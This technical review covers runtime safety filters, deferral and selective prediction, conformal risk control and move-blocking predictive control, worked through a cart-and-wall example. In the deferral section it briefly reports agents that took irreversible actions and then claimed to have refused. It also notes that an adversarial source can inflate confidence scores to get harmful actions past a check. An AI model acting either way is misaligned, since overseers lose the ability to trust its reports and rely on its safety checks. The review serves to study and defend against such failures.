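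In Black-Box Simplex, the advanced controller proposes one command. The baseline controller then generates a sequence that begins with this command and is meant to end safely. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the system would stay safe while following it and then repeating the last command forever. The cart's sequence could be "coast, brake, brake, brake, hold still". Aeroplanes can't hold still, but a group of them could end by flying in circles that don't intersect.

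If the decision module rejects the sequence, it executes the next command from the sequence it stored earlier. The system therefore stays safe even if both controllers are wrong, as long as the decision module and the model are correct and the first stored sequence was safe. This guarantee does not ensure that the system is useful, since a decision module that rejected every sequence would also meet it. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the advanced controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, if the baseline controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and if the decision module accepts every safe sequence.

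In a simulated test of the architecture, 15 F-16s controlled by neural networks had to cross a circle at the same time. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew them directly. With the decision module, all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart, and their paths resembled a roundabout.

*Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) applies the same principle to speed up predictive control. A neural network learns to imitate a slow optimiser and outputs a complete sequence of actions. The filter simulates the sequence once to check that it respects all constraints and ends in the terminal set. If the sequence is safe, the filter compares it with the stored plan and keeps the one with the lower objective value. Otherwise, it keeps the stored plan. It then executes the first action and adds one action from a trusted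 terminal controller to the end of the plan. This controller never leaves the terminal set, so the plan keeps its full length.

The cost comparison also ensures progress. In predictive control, the terminal controller must reduce the remaining cost at each step by at least the cost of that step. The stored plan's remaining cost therefore falls with every executed action, and the filter replaces the plan only with one whose cost is lower still. Hose and colleagues use this to prove that the system converges to its target, however bad the network is. In two simulated benchmarks, their method was 10 to 10,000 times faster than the optimiser. Using the network without the check led to constraint violations. A poor network would save at least as much time, but the filter would often reject its plans and follow old ones instead.

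The table shows how each filter responds if the cart is at 7 m and speed 3, its last accepted plan was to coast once and then brake, and the next proposal is to coast again.

| Filter | What it tests | What it executes if the proposal fails | Acceleration at 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive safety filter | whether a safe plan starts with the proposed action | the closest action that starts a safe plan, or the old plan | −0.17 |
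| Model predictive shielding | one proposed action, then the fallback | the fallback's action | −1 |
| Backup control barrier function, α = 1 | how quickly the fallback's margins would shrink | the closest input that meets the limit | −0.17 |
| gatekeeper | several lengths of the proposal, each followed by the fallback | the rest of the committed trajectory | −1 |
| Black-Box Simplex | a sequence from an unverified controller | the next stored command | −1 |
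| Safety-augmented neural control | a complete sequence from a neural network | the next action of the stored plan | −1 |

### How often the filters interfere

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare Backup CBF (the method of Chen and colleagues), model predictive shielding and gatekeeper. They prove that, given the same fallback and model, gatekeeper accepts the proposal in every state where model predictive shielding does. This is because model predictive shielding tests only a switch to the fallback after one control interval, while gatekeeper tests that switch and later ones. Wherever Backup CBF would leave the proposal unchanged, gatekeeper also accepts it, except possibly at the edge of that region.

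These results compare the filters in the same state. They do not prove that gatekeeper intervenes less over a whole run, because the filters' decisions lead to different states. Kim and colleagues therefore also simulated two tasks, with five trials each.

In the reach-avoid task, a robot has to travel along a hallway to a goal while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly comes through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback is to hide in a side pocket. In the highway task, a car drives along a clear lane, and the fallback is to cross a lane with another vehicle in it to reach an empty lane.

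| Task | Filter | Time under the proposed policy | Average time approved before the switch | Goal reached | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid | Backup CBF | 28.8% | – | no | 10.33 ms |
| Reach-avoid | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 0.06 s | no | 1.31 ms |
| Reach-avoid | gatekeeper | 87.5% | 6.00 s | yes | 10.86 ms |
| Reach-avoid | gatekeeper, parallel | 87.5% | 6.00 s | yes | 1.30 ms |
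| Highway | Backup CBF | 60.8% | – | yes | 27.90 ms |
| Highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | 0.03 s | yes | 2.64 ms |
| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | 6.00 s | yes | 3.63 ms |
| Highway | gatekeeper, parallel | 100% | 6.00 s | yes | 2.97 ms |

In the hallway, Backup CBF and model predictive shielding sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once and then left as soon as the filter found a later point at which it could safely switch to the fallback. On the highway, the other two filters made the car change lanes although its own lane was clear.

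gatekeeper's computing time depends on how soon its search succeeds. It tries the latest switching time first and stops at the first valid one. On the highway, the latest time, six seconds, was always valid, so the search was short. In the hallway it had to try more candidates. The parallel version simulates all of them at once, which made it about as fast as model predictive shielding. All the averages are below the 50 ms between decisions.

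Five trials per task are few, and both tasks pair a reasonable proposal with an awkward fallback, which favours a filter that can postpone the switch. In the cart and wall example, postponing never helps because coasting for longer only uses up stopping distance, so the two filters that test switching times would accept the same proposals. gatekeeper also loses its advantage if it simulates only a short time ahead or tests too few switching times.

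### An escape at the end of the prefix

Gatekeeper can approve several seconds of proposed actions in one decision, while the filter by Wabersich and Zeilinger corrects a single action each time it runs. Hose and colleagues' method falls between these two, because it checks a complete sequence but executes only the first action before it evaluates the network again. Zhou and colleagues describe shields and predictive safety filters as correcting one action per run, which is true of Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter but not of safety filters in general.

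Like gatekeeper, the prefix-acceptance algorithm of Zhou and colleagues can commit to many steps. The main difference is that gatekeeper checks for an escape from the final state before it commits, while prefix acceptance assumes that the trusted solver will find a safe action in whatever state the prefix reaches.

A prefix verifier that accepts only transitions to recoverable states does not need this assumption, but it would prevent the cart from rolling over the road crossing. The verifier could instead require an escape only at the end of the prefix, as gatekeeper does. It must then keep checking longer prefixes after one fails, because a longer one may pass. The controller must also execute the whole prefix, or at least check a new plan before stopping partway.

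The two methods also measure cost against different baselines. gatekeeper is designed to stay close to the proposal, which assumes that the source's plan is worth following if it is safe. Prefix acceptance compares the proposal with the trusted solver and rejects safe actions that would cost too much. On a power grid, gatekeeper would approve a safe but wasteful schedule. If it had to intervene, it would follow its stored plan without needing the solver.

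### What disturbances do to a commitment

With wind, friction or an inexact model, a sequence of actions no longer leads to one predictable state. The *forward-reachable set* contains every state the system could be in at a given time under any disturbance within stated bounds. Hsu and colleagues explain that a filter can simulate this set instead of a single trajectory. The set must never contain a failure state, and all of it must lie inside the terminal set by the end of the fallback.

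The reachable set usually grows with every step that passes without a new measurement. Suppose the cart starts 20 m from the wall at 3 m/s, and wind may push it up to 0.7 m closer in each second of motion. Stopping takes three seconds, so the cart may need up to 4.5 + 3 × 0.7 = 6.6 m to stop. The table compares checking the whole sequence at the start with checking before each second, when the air has been calm so far.

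| Second of coasting | Smallest possible gap afterwards, checked at the start | Smallest possible gap afterwards, checked just before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 m | 16.3 m |
| 2 | 12.6 m | 13.3 m |
| 3 | 8.9 m | 10.3 m |
| 4 | 5.2 m | 7.3 m |
| 5 | 1.5 m | 4.3 m |

A sequence check can commit to three seconds of coasting because at least 8.9 m will remain. A filter that observes the cart every second allows four seconds if no disturbance occurs, but only three in the worst wind.

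The sequence check doesn't necessarily make the cart brake sooner. After three calm seconds, the cart is at 11 m, and the fourth second of coasting will pass a new round of checking. In this example, the commitment adds one round of proposals and checks.

It matters more if the disturbance exceeds the assumed bounds. Suppose gusts push the cart 2.5 m closer to the wall in each of the first three seconds and then stop. A controller that has committed to coasting for three seconds ends up 3.5 m from the wall at speed 3 and is certain to crash. A filter that measures the gap every second brakes after two seconds, when the cart is 9 m away, and the cart stops 2 m from the wall. The guarantee covers neither case, but frequent measurement still gives some protection.

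A filter can combine long plans with frequent measurements. gatekeeper can look for a better trajectory at every step and keep the committed one as a reserve. A prefix verifier could likewise re-simulate the remaining actions after each measurement, which takes far less time than calling the solver. It would then need a stored escape in case the remaining actions no longer pass.

### Keeping the uncertainty small

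Feedback can stop the reachable set from growing without limit. *Tube-based predictive control* plans a trajectory for calm conditions and surrounds it with a tube that contains every possible deviation. A second controller steers the system back towards the planned trajectory. If each second this controller removes half of any deviation and the wind adds at most 0.7 m, the deviation never exceeds 0.7/(1 − 0.5) = 1.4 m. Without corrections, it could reach 4.2 m after six seconds. The plan can't use full braking, because some must be left for the second controller's corrections.

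The full version of Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter works in a similar way. It plans with the most likely model and makes the constraints stricter for each step further into the future. If ε is the basic safety margin and a deviation shrinks by a factor of √ρ per step, the constraints at step i become tighter by

εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ)

In the pendulum test, ε was 0.02 and ρ was 0.99. By the end of the 20-step plan, the margin grew to 38 percent of the original limits. With these values, a 58-step plan would leave no room, so a longer plan is not always better. The filter also avoids states and actions for which its model is too uncertain. Its guarantee is probabilistic and holds for the whole run only if the model error stays within its bound at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the pendulum's margins by running simulations, so the theorem supports the filter's design but does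 not justify those particular margins.

Hsu and colleagues describe *reachability-based trajectory design*, in which engineers calculate the possible tracking errors around a whole family of trajectories at the design stage. At runtime, the robot rules out every trajectory from which it might not be able to stop without a collision. Pflueger and Everett report that robust versions of model predictive shielding estimate the chance of recovery by simulating many random disturbances. These versions therefore give only a probabilistic guarantee. For Backup CBF, *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles uncertain model parameters, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles errors in the estimated state.

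Even a small error outside the assumed bounds can leave a filter without a safe plan. After the predictive safety filter's gentle correction at 7 m, the cart has exactly enough room to stop. If a gust then moves it one centimetre closer to the wall, no safe plan exists, and following the stored plan ends in a collision. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a recovery mechanism. A second optimisation problem allows the plan to violate the state constraints at a penalty, so the problem always has a solution, and following these solutions brings the system back to states where the original filter works. This helps if the constraint is a temperature limit that the system can briefly exceed, or if the filter has kept a margin before the real danger, but it cannot help a cart that no longer has enough room to stop.

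## What safety do selective prediction and deferral offer?

Selective prediction and deferral can keep a model's average error rate low, but they do not show that its next action is safe. They estimate how likely the model is to be right about the current input. If the estimate is too low, the model gives no answer or an expert takes over. Selective prediction needs only a confidence score and a set of past examples with known answers, whereas shields, barrier functions and simulated fallbacks need a model of the system and a definition of failure because they check where an action would lead.

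### Answering only when confident

A *selective predictor* is a model combined with a rule that decides which of its answers to use. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. If a classifier labels 600 out of 1,000 images and gets 12 of them wrong, its coverage is 60 percent and its selective risk is 2 percent.

The usual rule accepts an answer if its confidence score reaches a threshold. For a neural network that outputs a probability for each label, the score can be the highest probability. The probabilities don't have to be accurate, as long as right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. Designers can therefore set a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks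 for Selective Classification* (2024) explains.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) showed how to choose the threshold so that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a target with high probability. Their algorithm tries a threshold on labelled examples, counts the errors among the accepted answers and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. Suppose it accepts 1,000 answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 0.7 percent, the chance of this would be only about 0.1 percent, so the algorithm can rule out higher rates with 99.9 percent confidence. It then adjusts the threshold to bring the upper limit close to the target. Because it tests several thresholds, each test needs a stricter confidence level.

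They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. With a target risk of 2 percent and 99.9 percent confidence, one network answered 59 percent of the test images and got 1.9 percent of those wrong. Image classifiers have improved greatly since 2017, but the statistical reasoning is still used. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets a similar upper limit on errors in language models' answers.

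The guarantee requires the labelled examples and the future inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution. The algorithm's upper limit on the risk holds even with a poor confidence score, but the algorithm may then leave most inputs unanswered or fail to reach the target.

Some designers train a model to abstain instead of adding a threshold after training. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of such training comes largely from better answers and much less from better decisions about when to abstain.

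### Counting the expert's errors

Selective risk ignores what happens to the inputs that the model leaves unanswered. In practice somebody usually has to decide those cases, and that person or program also makes mistakes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore proposed *learning to defer*, which trains the model to reduce the errors of the whole system. The quantity to minimise is the sum over all examples of

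(1 − s) × model's loss + s × expert's loss

where s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers. The older approach, *rejection learning*, charges the same penalty for every deferral, which amounts to assuming that the expert is equally good at everything.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A rejection rule would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the system makes fewer errors when the model decides despite its uncertainty.

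Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when every error counts the same, the best rule is for the model to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. Under this rule, a model that is 70 percent likely to be right keeps a case if the expert's chance is 65 percent, but a model that is 95 percent likely to be right defers to an expert whose chance is 99 percent.

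Minimising the number of errors directly is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag designed a smoother loss function. They proved that it is *consistent*, meaning that a sufficiently flexible model learns the best rule if it minimises this loss with unlimited data. They also bounded how much worse a system that directly minimises errors on limited data can be than the best system of its kind. Neither result limits the number of errors, since even the best system may make many.

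In one experiment, a simulated human labelled small images with 95.2 percent accuracy. Combining the human with a model raised accuracy to 96.3 percent. The model classified 52 percent of the images, with 99.2 percent accuracy, and deferred the rest to the human. These figures imply that the human was right on only about 93 percent of the deferred images, because the model classified the easier ones. A system that estimated the model's and the human's confidence separately and compared them reached 95.1 percent, no better than the human alone.

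Low average error can also hide a high error rate for some inputs. Mozannar and Sontag measured how often harmless tweets were wrongly flagged as offensive. The rates for tweets in African-American English and for other tweets differed by 23 percentage points with the classifier and 3 points with a simulated expert. The difference rose to 45 points when a confidence rule chose which of the two judged each tweet.

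### From single answers to sequences

If a model acts for 100 steps and each accepted action has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same reasoning to calculate how long a task a model can complete. The chance of an error-free run falls to one half after about 34 steps at 98 percent accuracy per step, and after about 693 steps at 99.9 percent.

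These figures may not match the failure rate of a real system. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also reports that language models' accuracy changes over long tasks and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. In a control system, many errors are harmless, such as when a cart brakes too early and only loses time.

Errors can also cluster where they do the most damage. Suppose a cart starts 154 m from a wall at 3 m/s. It can coast for 49 seconds, until it is 7 m from the wall, but it has to start braking at its 50th decision. A model that always coasts gets only that decision wrong, an error rate of 2 percent, yet every run ends in a crash. Independent errors at the same rate would occur in only 64 percent of runs. Without assuming independence, the only general limit on the risk of a run is the sum of the risks of its steps, here 50 × 2 percent = 100 percent.

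A confidence threshold does not help if the model is as confident at 7 m as at 70 m. Designers could assign a much higher loss to coasting at 7 m than to braking too early, but they would first have to know which errors lead to a crash, which is what a shield determines in advance.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) measures risk for a whole run. At each step the agent produces a set of possible answers, and the run counts as an error if any set omits the true answer. Operators cannot monitor the error rate during a run because they do not yet know the true answers. They can observe how often the agent asks for help, but an agent that rarely asks may still be wrong often.

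Deferral also has to come early enough. If the model hands over control when the cart is 4 m from the wall at speed 3, even a perfect expert cannot prevent the crash. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagined a driving network that recognises an unfamiliar situation and alerts the human driver in advance. This is safe only if the car can still recover when the driver reacts. Software agents can also defer too late. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use tools, found cases in which an agent took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

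### When the calibration data no longer apply

A controller's action changes the next state, unlike an image classifier's answer, which does not affect the next image. As with the calibrated value test, the controller can therefore reach states missing from the calibration data, where the measured error rate may no longer apply.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a system in which a small language model decides at each step whether to call a larger one. The designers adjusted its confidence scores to be accurate on average, but they note that this does not bound the chance of a wrong decision in any particular case. They also say they did not check whether steps within a run are exchangeable, a condition that a conformal guarantee would require.

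One remedy is to consider the long-term effects of deferring. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) compares the expected outcome if the model acts now with the expected outcome if the human expert does, assuming in both cases that some mixture of model and expert will make the remaining decisions. This corrects the short-sightedness of a step-by-step rule, but it depends on estimates of long-term outcomes, which can be wrong in states that the data rarely cover.

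If the confidence score comes from the source of the actions, an adversarial source can give a harmful action the highest score. A separate trusted program could calculate the score, but the adversary could still search for harmful actions that this program rates highly. Calibration examples from ordinary operation contain few such actions, so the measured error rate does not apply to these actions. Even an honest source needs a new calibration after retraining.

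### Deferring part of a sequence

Most deferral methods hand the whole output to an expert, which is wasteful if only part of it is doubtful. Rayan and Tewari (2025) propose two methods for deferring part of an output in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*. *Token-level deferral* decides whether to defer each element of the sequence, such as a word in a summary, and the model continues from whatever the expert supplied. *One-time deferral* picks a single point after which the expert completes the sequence. It suits experts that cannot produce one element at a time, such as an optimisation solver.

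One-time deferral was tested on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, here 50. A neural network chose the first part of the route and a solver completed it. For news summaries, a small language model deferred to a larger one. The table shows how much each method reduced the average loss compared with deferring at random, over all possible amounts of deferral.

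| What the model defers | How it decides | Route planning | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole output | best of seven rules | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| Everything after one point | trained rule | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Everything after one point | best confidence rule | −4.4% | −1.5% |
| Single tokens | trained rule | – | 7.6% |
| Single tokens | best confidence rule | – | 5.5% |

Even a perfect rule would have improved the summaries by only 15.5 percent on this measure. Token-level deferral has a clear advantage, but the 2.4 percent gain from one-time deferral is smaller than the variation between the five runs.

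One-time deferral resembles prefix acceptance because a trusted solver takes over after an untrusted model has chosen the first steps. In route planning, however, the solver can complete any partial route that visits no city twice, so a bad opening makes the trip longer but never impossible. A cart that has coasted to 4 m, by contrast, has no safe completion. Rayan and Tewari prove that their training losses are consistent, and they bound how far a rule trained on limited data may fall short of the best one. They do not bound the probability of a failure, and their method has no check that would reject an unsafe prefix.

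### Limiting the average loss

*Conformal risk control* can limit other losses besides the error rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting for which

(total loss on n calibration examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss on one example and α is the target. The extra B allows for the worst outcome on the next input. With 99 examples, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 5 percent, the total calibration loss may be at most 4. The expected loss on the next input is then at most 5 percent, provided that it is exchangeable with the calibration examples and that a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any example.

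In a test on medical images, the program had to mark the pixels that belonged to intestinal polyps and miss at most 10 percent of them on average. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, it missed an average of 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the miss rate probably exceeded 10 percent in many divisions. The guarantee permits this because it covers only the average, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds with high probability for the threshold chosen.

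Selective risk can break the requirement about caution because it can rise when the threshold becomes stricter. For the classifier that gave 600 answers, 12 of them wrong, a stricter threshold that removes 300 correct answers and no wrong ones raises the selective risk from 2 to 4 percent. Conformal risk control can directly limit the share of *all* inputs that receive a wrong answer (1.2 percent in this example), because a stricter threshold never adds wrong answers. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to losses that can rise with caution, if the chosen setting is *stable*, meaning that it depends little on any single calibration example.

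Limiting the error rate of each stage in a system does not automatically limit the overall error rate. Suppose one language model answers 60 percent of queries with a 2 percent error rate and passes the rest to a second model, which has a 5 percent error rate on them. The overall error rate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 percent. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that existing guarantees for such systems do not by themselves measure how much each stage contributes to the overall rate.

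For sequences, engineers can treat each complete run as a single calibration example, as *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) does for software agents that search for information and use tools. Only whole runs then have to be exchangeable, so the steps within a run may depend on one another. This avoids compounding step errors, because the target applies to the whole run.

Certifying a low risk also takes many runs. Even if none of the n runs fails, the formula requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, so a target of 1 percent takes at least 99 runs, and one in a billion would take almost a billion.

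The method also assumes that more caution never makes a run riskier, which can be false for a moving vehicle. At the road crossing described earlier, a stricter threshold could make the cart hand control to a braking expert one second too soon, so that it stops on the road.

### Staying close to a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit how far a new policy may depart from one whose average risk is already acceptable. If the safe policy chooses an action with probability π₀ and the new one with probability π, the combined policy chooses it with a probability proportional to

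min(π, βπ₀)

A small β gives the safe policy and a large one gives the new policy. Suppose the safe policy takes a bold action 10 percent of the time and the new one takes it 80 percent of the time, and both otherwise take a cautious action. With β = 2, both actions have a value of 0.2, so the combined policy chooses each half the time. If the bold action breaks a constraint in 10 percent of cases and the cautious one never does, the risk of breaking it is 1 percent for the safe policy, 8 percent for the new one and 5 percent for the combination.

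To choose β without trying out the new policy, the method reweights data from earlier policies, starting with the safe one. An action that the combined policy would choose five times as often counts five times as much. The method starts with a small β and increases it until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the next action, would exceed the target α. The expected loss is then at most α plus a term that is larger when removing one observation could change β substantially.

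In simulated experiments on selecting training data, the method kept constraint violations at its target of 20 percent. On some datasets it also produced a better predictor than the unrestricted policy. In a task modelled on the design of biological molecules, more than 80 percent of the unrestricted policy's proposals soon became infeasible. Limiting the rate of infeasible proposals slightly improved the final designs when the limit was above 60 percent, probably because the policy wasted fewer trials. A limit this high is reasonable when a violation only wastes a trial, but not when it destroys a vehicle.

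The theorem uses exact weights, which are too slow to compute, so the experiments used approximations. Prinster and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee is an average over situations and may reveal little about a particular action. The guarantee also requires the distribution of situations to stay stable, which is hard to satisfy when the controller's actions determine the next state. Treating a whole run as one action would avoid this problem, but small differences between the policies would then multiply. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to choose each of 100 actions, it is almost 14,000 times as likely to produce that run, so a few observations could dominate the estimate.

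### When nobody can define failure

An exact verifier needs a rule such as d ≥ v²/2, and many tasks have no such rule. For example, nobody can write a formula for whether a medical claim is true or a mole is a melanoma. People can still label examples, and those labels can be used to fit a confidence rule.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on answers to medical questions. In the dataset they used, a language model had split each answer into claims, with labels based on reference answers. Their program removed claims with low confidence scores and measured the share of remaining claims that were false. This share stayed at or below every target they tried, and the program retained at least as many true claims as earlier methods. The result depends on the quality of the labels and applies to similar questions. A shield could not have performed this task.

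A confidence rule can also help systems that have an exact check, such as a shield, because the shield depends on correct sensor data. If a drone's vision system has low confidence, the drone can slow down or ask a human operator. This reduces the average number of missed obstacles if the confidence scores are informative, but it does not extend the shield's worst-case guarantee.

When engineers combine an exact check with a confidence rule, the check should determine which actions are permissible, and the rule should only reject some of the actions that pass. Prefix acceptance uses its calibrated value test this way, to reject prefixes that are safe but perform poorly. The confidence rule must not apply to the fallback, because it could then block emergency braking.

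## What does move-blocking predictive control hold fixed, and does it remain safe?

Move-blocking predictive control plans several steps ahead but keeps its planned inputs constant over blocks of steps, so it has fewer numbers to optimise. The controller computes the sequence with a trusted optimiser, normally executes only the first input and then plans again, whereas prefix acceptance verifies a sequence from an untrusted source. Blocking restricts which plans are possible, and in its simplest form it can leave the controller without any plan while the system is still in a safe state.

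### Planning with fewer free inputs

In *model predictive control*, the controller solves an optimisation problem at every step. It uses a model's predictions to find the N future inputs that minimise an objective function and respect all limits on states and inputs. It applies the first input, measures the new state and solves the problem again. The predictive safety filter works the same way, except that its objective function is the distance from a proposed action.

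A controller with one input and a horizon of 20 steps has 20 numbers to choose. If it holds each input for four steps, as *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of Prosumer District Heating Networks* (2025) does, only 5 remain. A *blocking matrix* M turns the short list of inputs ũ into the full plan u:

u = Mũ

Here M has 20 rows, one per step, and 5 columns, one per block. Each row has a 1 in the column for its step's block and zeros elsewhere. For a horizon of four steps and blocks of two, the rows are (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). The short list (−1, −0.5) becomes the plan (−1, −1, −0.5, −0.5).

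Blocks can have different lengths. One example in *Least restrictive move-blocking model predictive control* (Gondhalekar and Imura, 2008) reduces 50 inputs to 2 by leaving the first free and holding the second for the other 49 steps. *DR-MPC* (2026) plans the forces on a walking robot's feet and starts a new block whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground, if there are enough blocks.

The optimiser can still check the constraints at every step, as *A Game-Theoretic MPC Planner for Cooperative and Adversarial Drone Coordination* (2026) does, so it detects a collision even in the middle of a block. But move-blocking rules out some safe plans. With blocks of two, for example, the cart cannot plan to brake for three seconds and then coast for one.

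### How a safe cart ends up without a plan

A controller is *recursively feasible* if, once its optimisation problem has a solution, it has one at every later step. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial, explains the usual way to achieve this. The plan must end in a terminal set, so that at the next step the controller can drop the input it has just applied and add a safe one at the end, as in Hose and colleagues' method. This shifted plan is a solution to the new problem, though the optimiser may find a better one.

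With blocking, the shifted plan may no longer fit the blocks. Suppose the controller plans four seconds ahead in two-second blocks, and the cart must be at rest at the end. The cart starts 8 m from the wall, moving at 4 m/s. It can stop in time only by braking fully throughout, which takes exactly 8 m. The plan (−1, −1, −1, −1) fits the blocks, so the problem has a solution.

One second later, the cart is at 4.5 m and its speed is 3. The shifted plan is (−1, −1, −1, 0), but move blocking rules it out because the second block contains two different inputs. The best plan still allowed is to brake fully for two seconds and then at half strength for two more. The table shows the gap that each plan would leave.

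| Plan from 4.5 m at speed 3 | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | After 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted: −1, −1, −1, 0 | 2 m | 0.5 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Best blocked: −1, −1, −0.5, −0.5 | 2 m | 0.5 m | −0.25 m | −0.5 m |

The blocked plan needs 5 m, so the optimiser reports that there is no solution, although the cart can still stop.

Replanning in the middle of a block causes this. If the cart had executed both seconds of its first block, it would have been at 2 m with speed 2, and the blocked plan (−1, −1, 0, 0) would have stopped it exactly at the wall.

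This failure could also affect prefix acceptance if its fallback were a blocked optimiser. A verifier that tests d ≥ v²/2 would accept a prefix ending at 4.5 m and speed 3, but such a fallback could not recover from that state.

Blocking also undermines the usual proof of *asymptotic stability*, meaning that the system settles at its target and small disturbances cause only small deviations. Like the convergence proof of Hose and colleagues, this proof requires the plan's remaining cost to fall at every step. The cost may rise if the shifted plan does not fit the blocks.

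### Shifting the blocks

Cagienard, Grieder and colleagues (2004), in *Move blocking strategies in receding horizon control*, surveyed existing blocking schemes and showed that these schemes did not guarantee stability or constraint satisfaction. To fix this, they proposed *moving window blocking* (journal version 2007), in which the controller changes the blocks at each step so that their boundaries stay at the same points in time. After one second, the cart's first block has one second left, and its second block still has two. The plan (−1, −1, −1) fits these blocks and stops the cart in 4.5 m.

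*Parallel Move Blocking Model Predictive Control* (Longo, Kerrigan and colleagues, 2011) describes a simple version of this scheme. The horizon shrinks until the first block runs out, and the controller then adds a full block at the end. The terminal set must therefore contain only states from which the system can stay safe while holding one input for the whole new block. A cart at rest can do this by holding its acceleration at zero.

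Longo and colleagues also propose solving the problems for all positions of the blocks in parallel and applying the first input of the solution with the lowest objective value. The problem whose blocks fit the remainder of the previous plan always has a solution. They prove stability for linear systems. In a simulation with five parallel problems, they assumed that each optimisation could take at most 0.02 seconds. The ordinary controller could then make a decision every 0.95 seconds and the blocked one every 0.2 seconds. The blocked controller had the lower total objective value because it reacted sooner, even though its plans were less flexible.

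Shifting the blocks is especially simple when the task has a fixed end time, because the horizon keeps shrinking until the end and the controller never needs to add a block. Farooqi, Fagiano and Colaneri (2018), in *On shrinking horizon move-blocking predictive control*, use this for trains that must reach the next station on schedule, which can involve thousands of control steps. With 60 steps and blocks of 20, the controller starts with three free inputs. After ten steps, the first block has ten steps left, and after 20 steps, only two free inputs remain. They prove that if the model is exact and the first problem has a solution, all later problems have one too, and the train reaches the required final state on time. To handle modelling errors, they let the controller relax some constraints.

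The number of free inputs falls during such a run, although the computer could handle more. Schitz, Dauer and Mercorelli (2024), in *Robust Maneuver Planning With Scalable Prediction Horizons*, therefore split a remaining block in two whenever the first block runs out. Splitting a block cannot remove a solution, because the optimiser can give both halves the same value. They combine the method with a tube, so the guarantee also covers disturbances within stated bounds. Their example is a simulated helicopter landing on a sloping platform with a horizon of 300 steps. The number of constraints at that length also slows the optimiser, and replacing them with a smaller, slightly stricter set cut computing time about tenfold. *Robust Helicopter Ship Deck Landing With Guaranteed Timing* (2026) also combines move blocking with a tube, for landings on ships.

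### Restricting the next state

Gondhalekar and Imura keep the blocks fixed and instead require the first predicted state to lie in the *maximal controlled invariant feasible set*. This set contains every state from which the blocked problem has a solution and some choice of inputs keeps it solvable forever. For the cart, which may also back away from the wall, this means staying at least 5 m from the wall at speed 3 and 8.5 m at speed 4. The controller would therefore never let the cart reach 8 m at speed 4.

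The restriction can shrink the safe set. Gondhalekar and Imura tested a system with the same law of motion as the cart, using the plan with two free inputs out of 50, and found a set 35 percent smaller than the largest safe set. It was only 6 percent smaller when they blocked the corrections to a standard feedback controller instead of the inputs themselves. In this variant, called *offset blocking*, the planned input can still change within a block as the predicted state changes.

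They then recovered the whole safe set by relaxing the constraints on later predicted states. Only the first predicted state has to be safe, because the controller executes only the first input. At 4.5 m and speed 3, the relaxed problem could accept the blocked plan that ends half a metre beyond the wall. The plan's first input is full braking, which takes the cart to 2 m and speed 2, where it can still stop. The controller plans again from there instead of following the rest of the blocked plan, so the cart does not hit the wall.

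The relaxed controller is thus kept safe by the same test as a shield, that the next state lies in the largest safe set, and it has the same difficulty, that somebody has to compute that set. In the example, the average running cost was 14 percent higher than without blocking, while offset blocking made no measurable difference. Neither version has a general proof of stability.

A safe first step is not enough if the controller executes later steps of the plan too. A prefix verifier that used these relaxed constraints could approve actions that lead to the collision.

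### Keeping the previous plan

The controller can also store the shifted plan and use it when the optimiser finds nothing better, as Makarow, Rösmann and Bertram (2021) propose in *Suboptimal nonlinear model predictive control with input move-blocking*. The stored plan need not fit the blocks, so at 4.5 m the cart continues with (−1, −1, −1, 0) and stops at the wall. Hose and colleagues protect their neural network's plans by the same principle.

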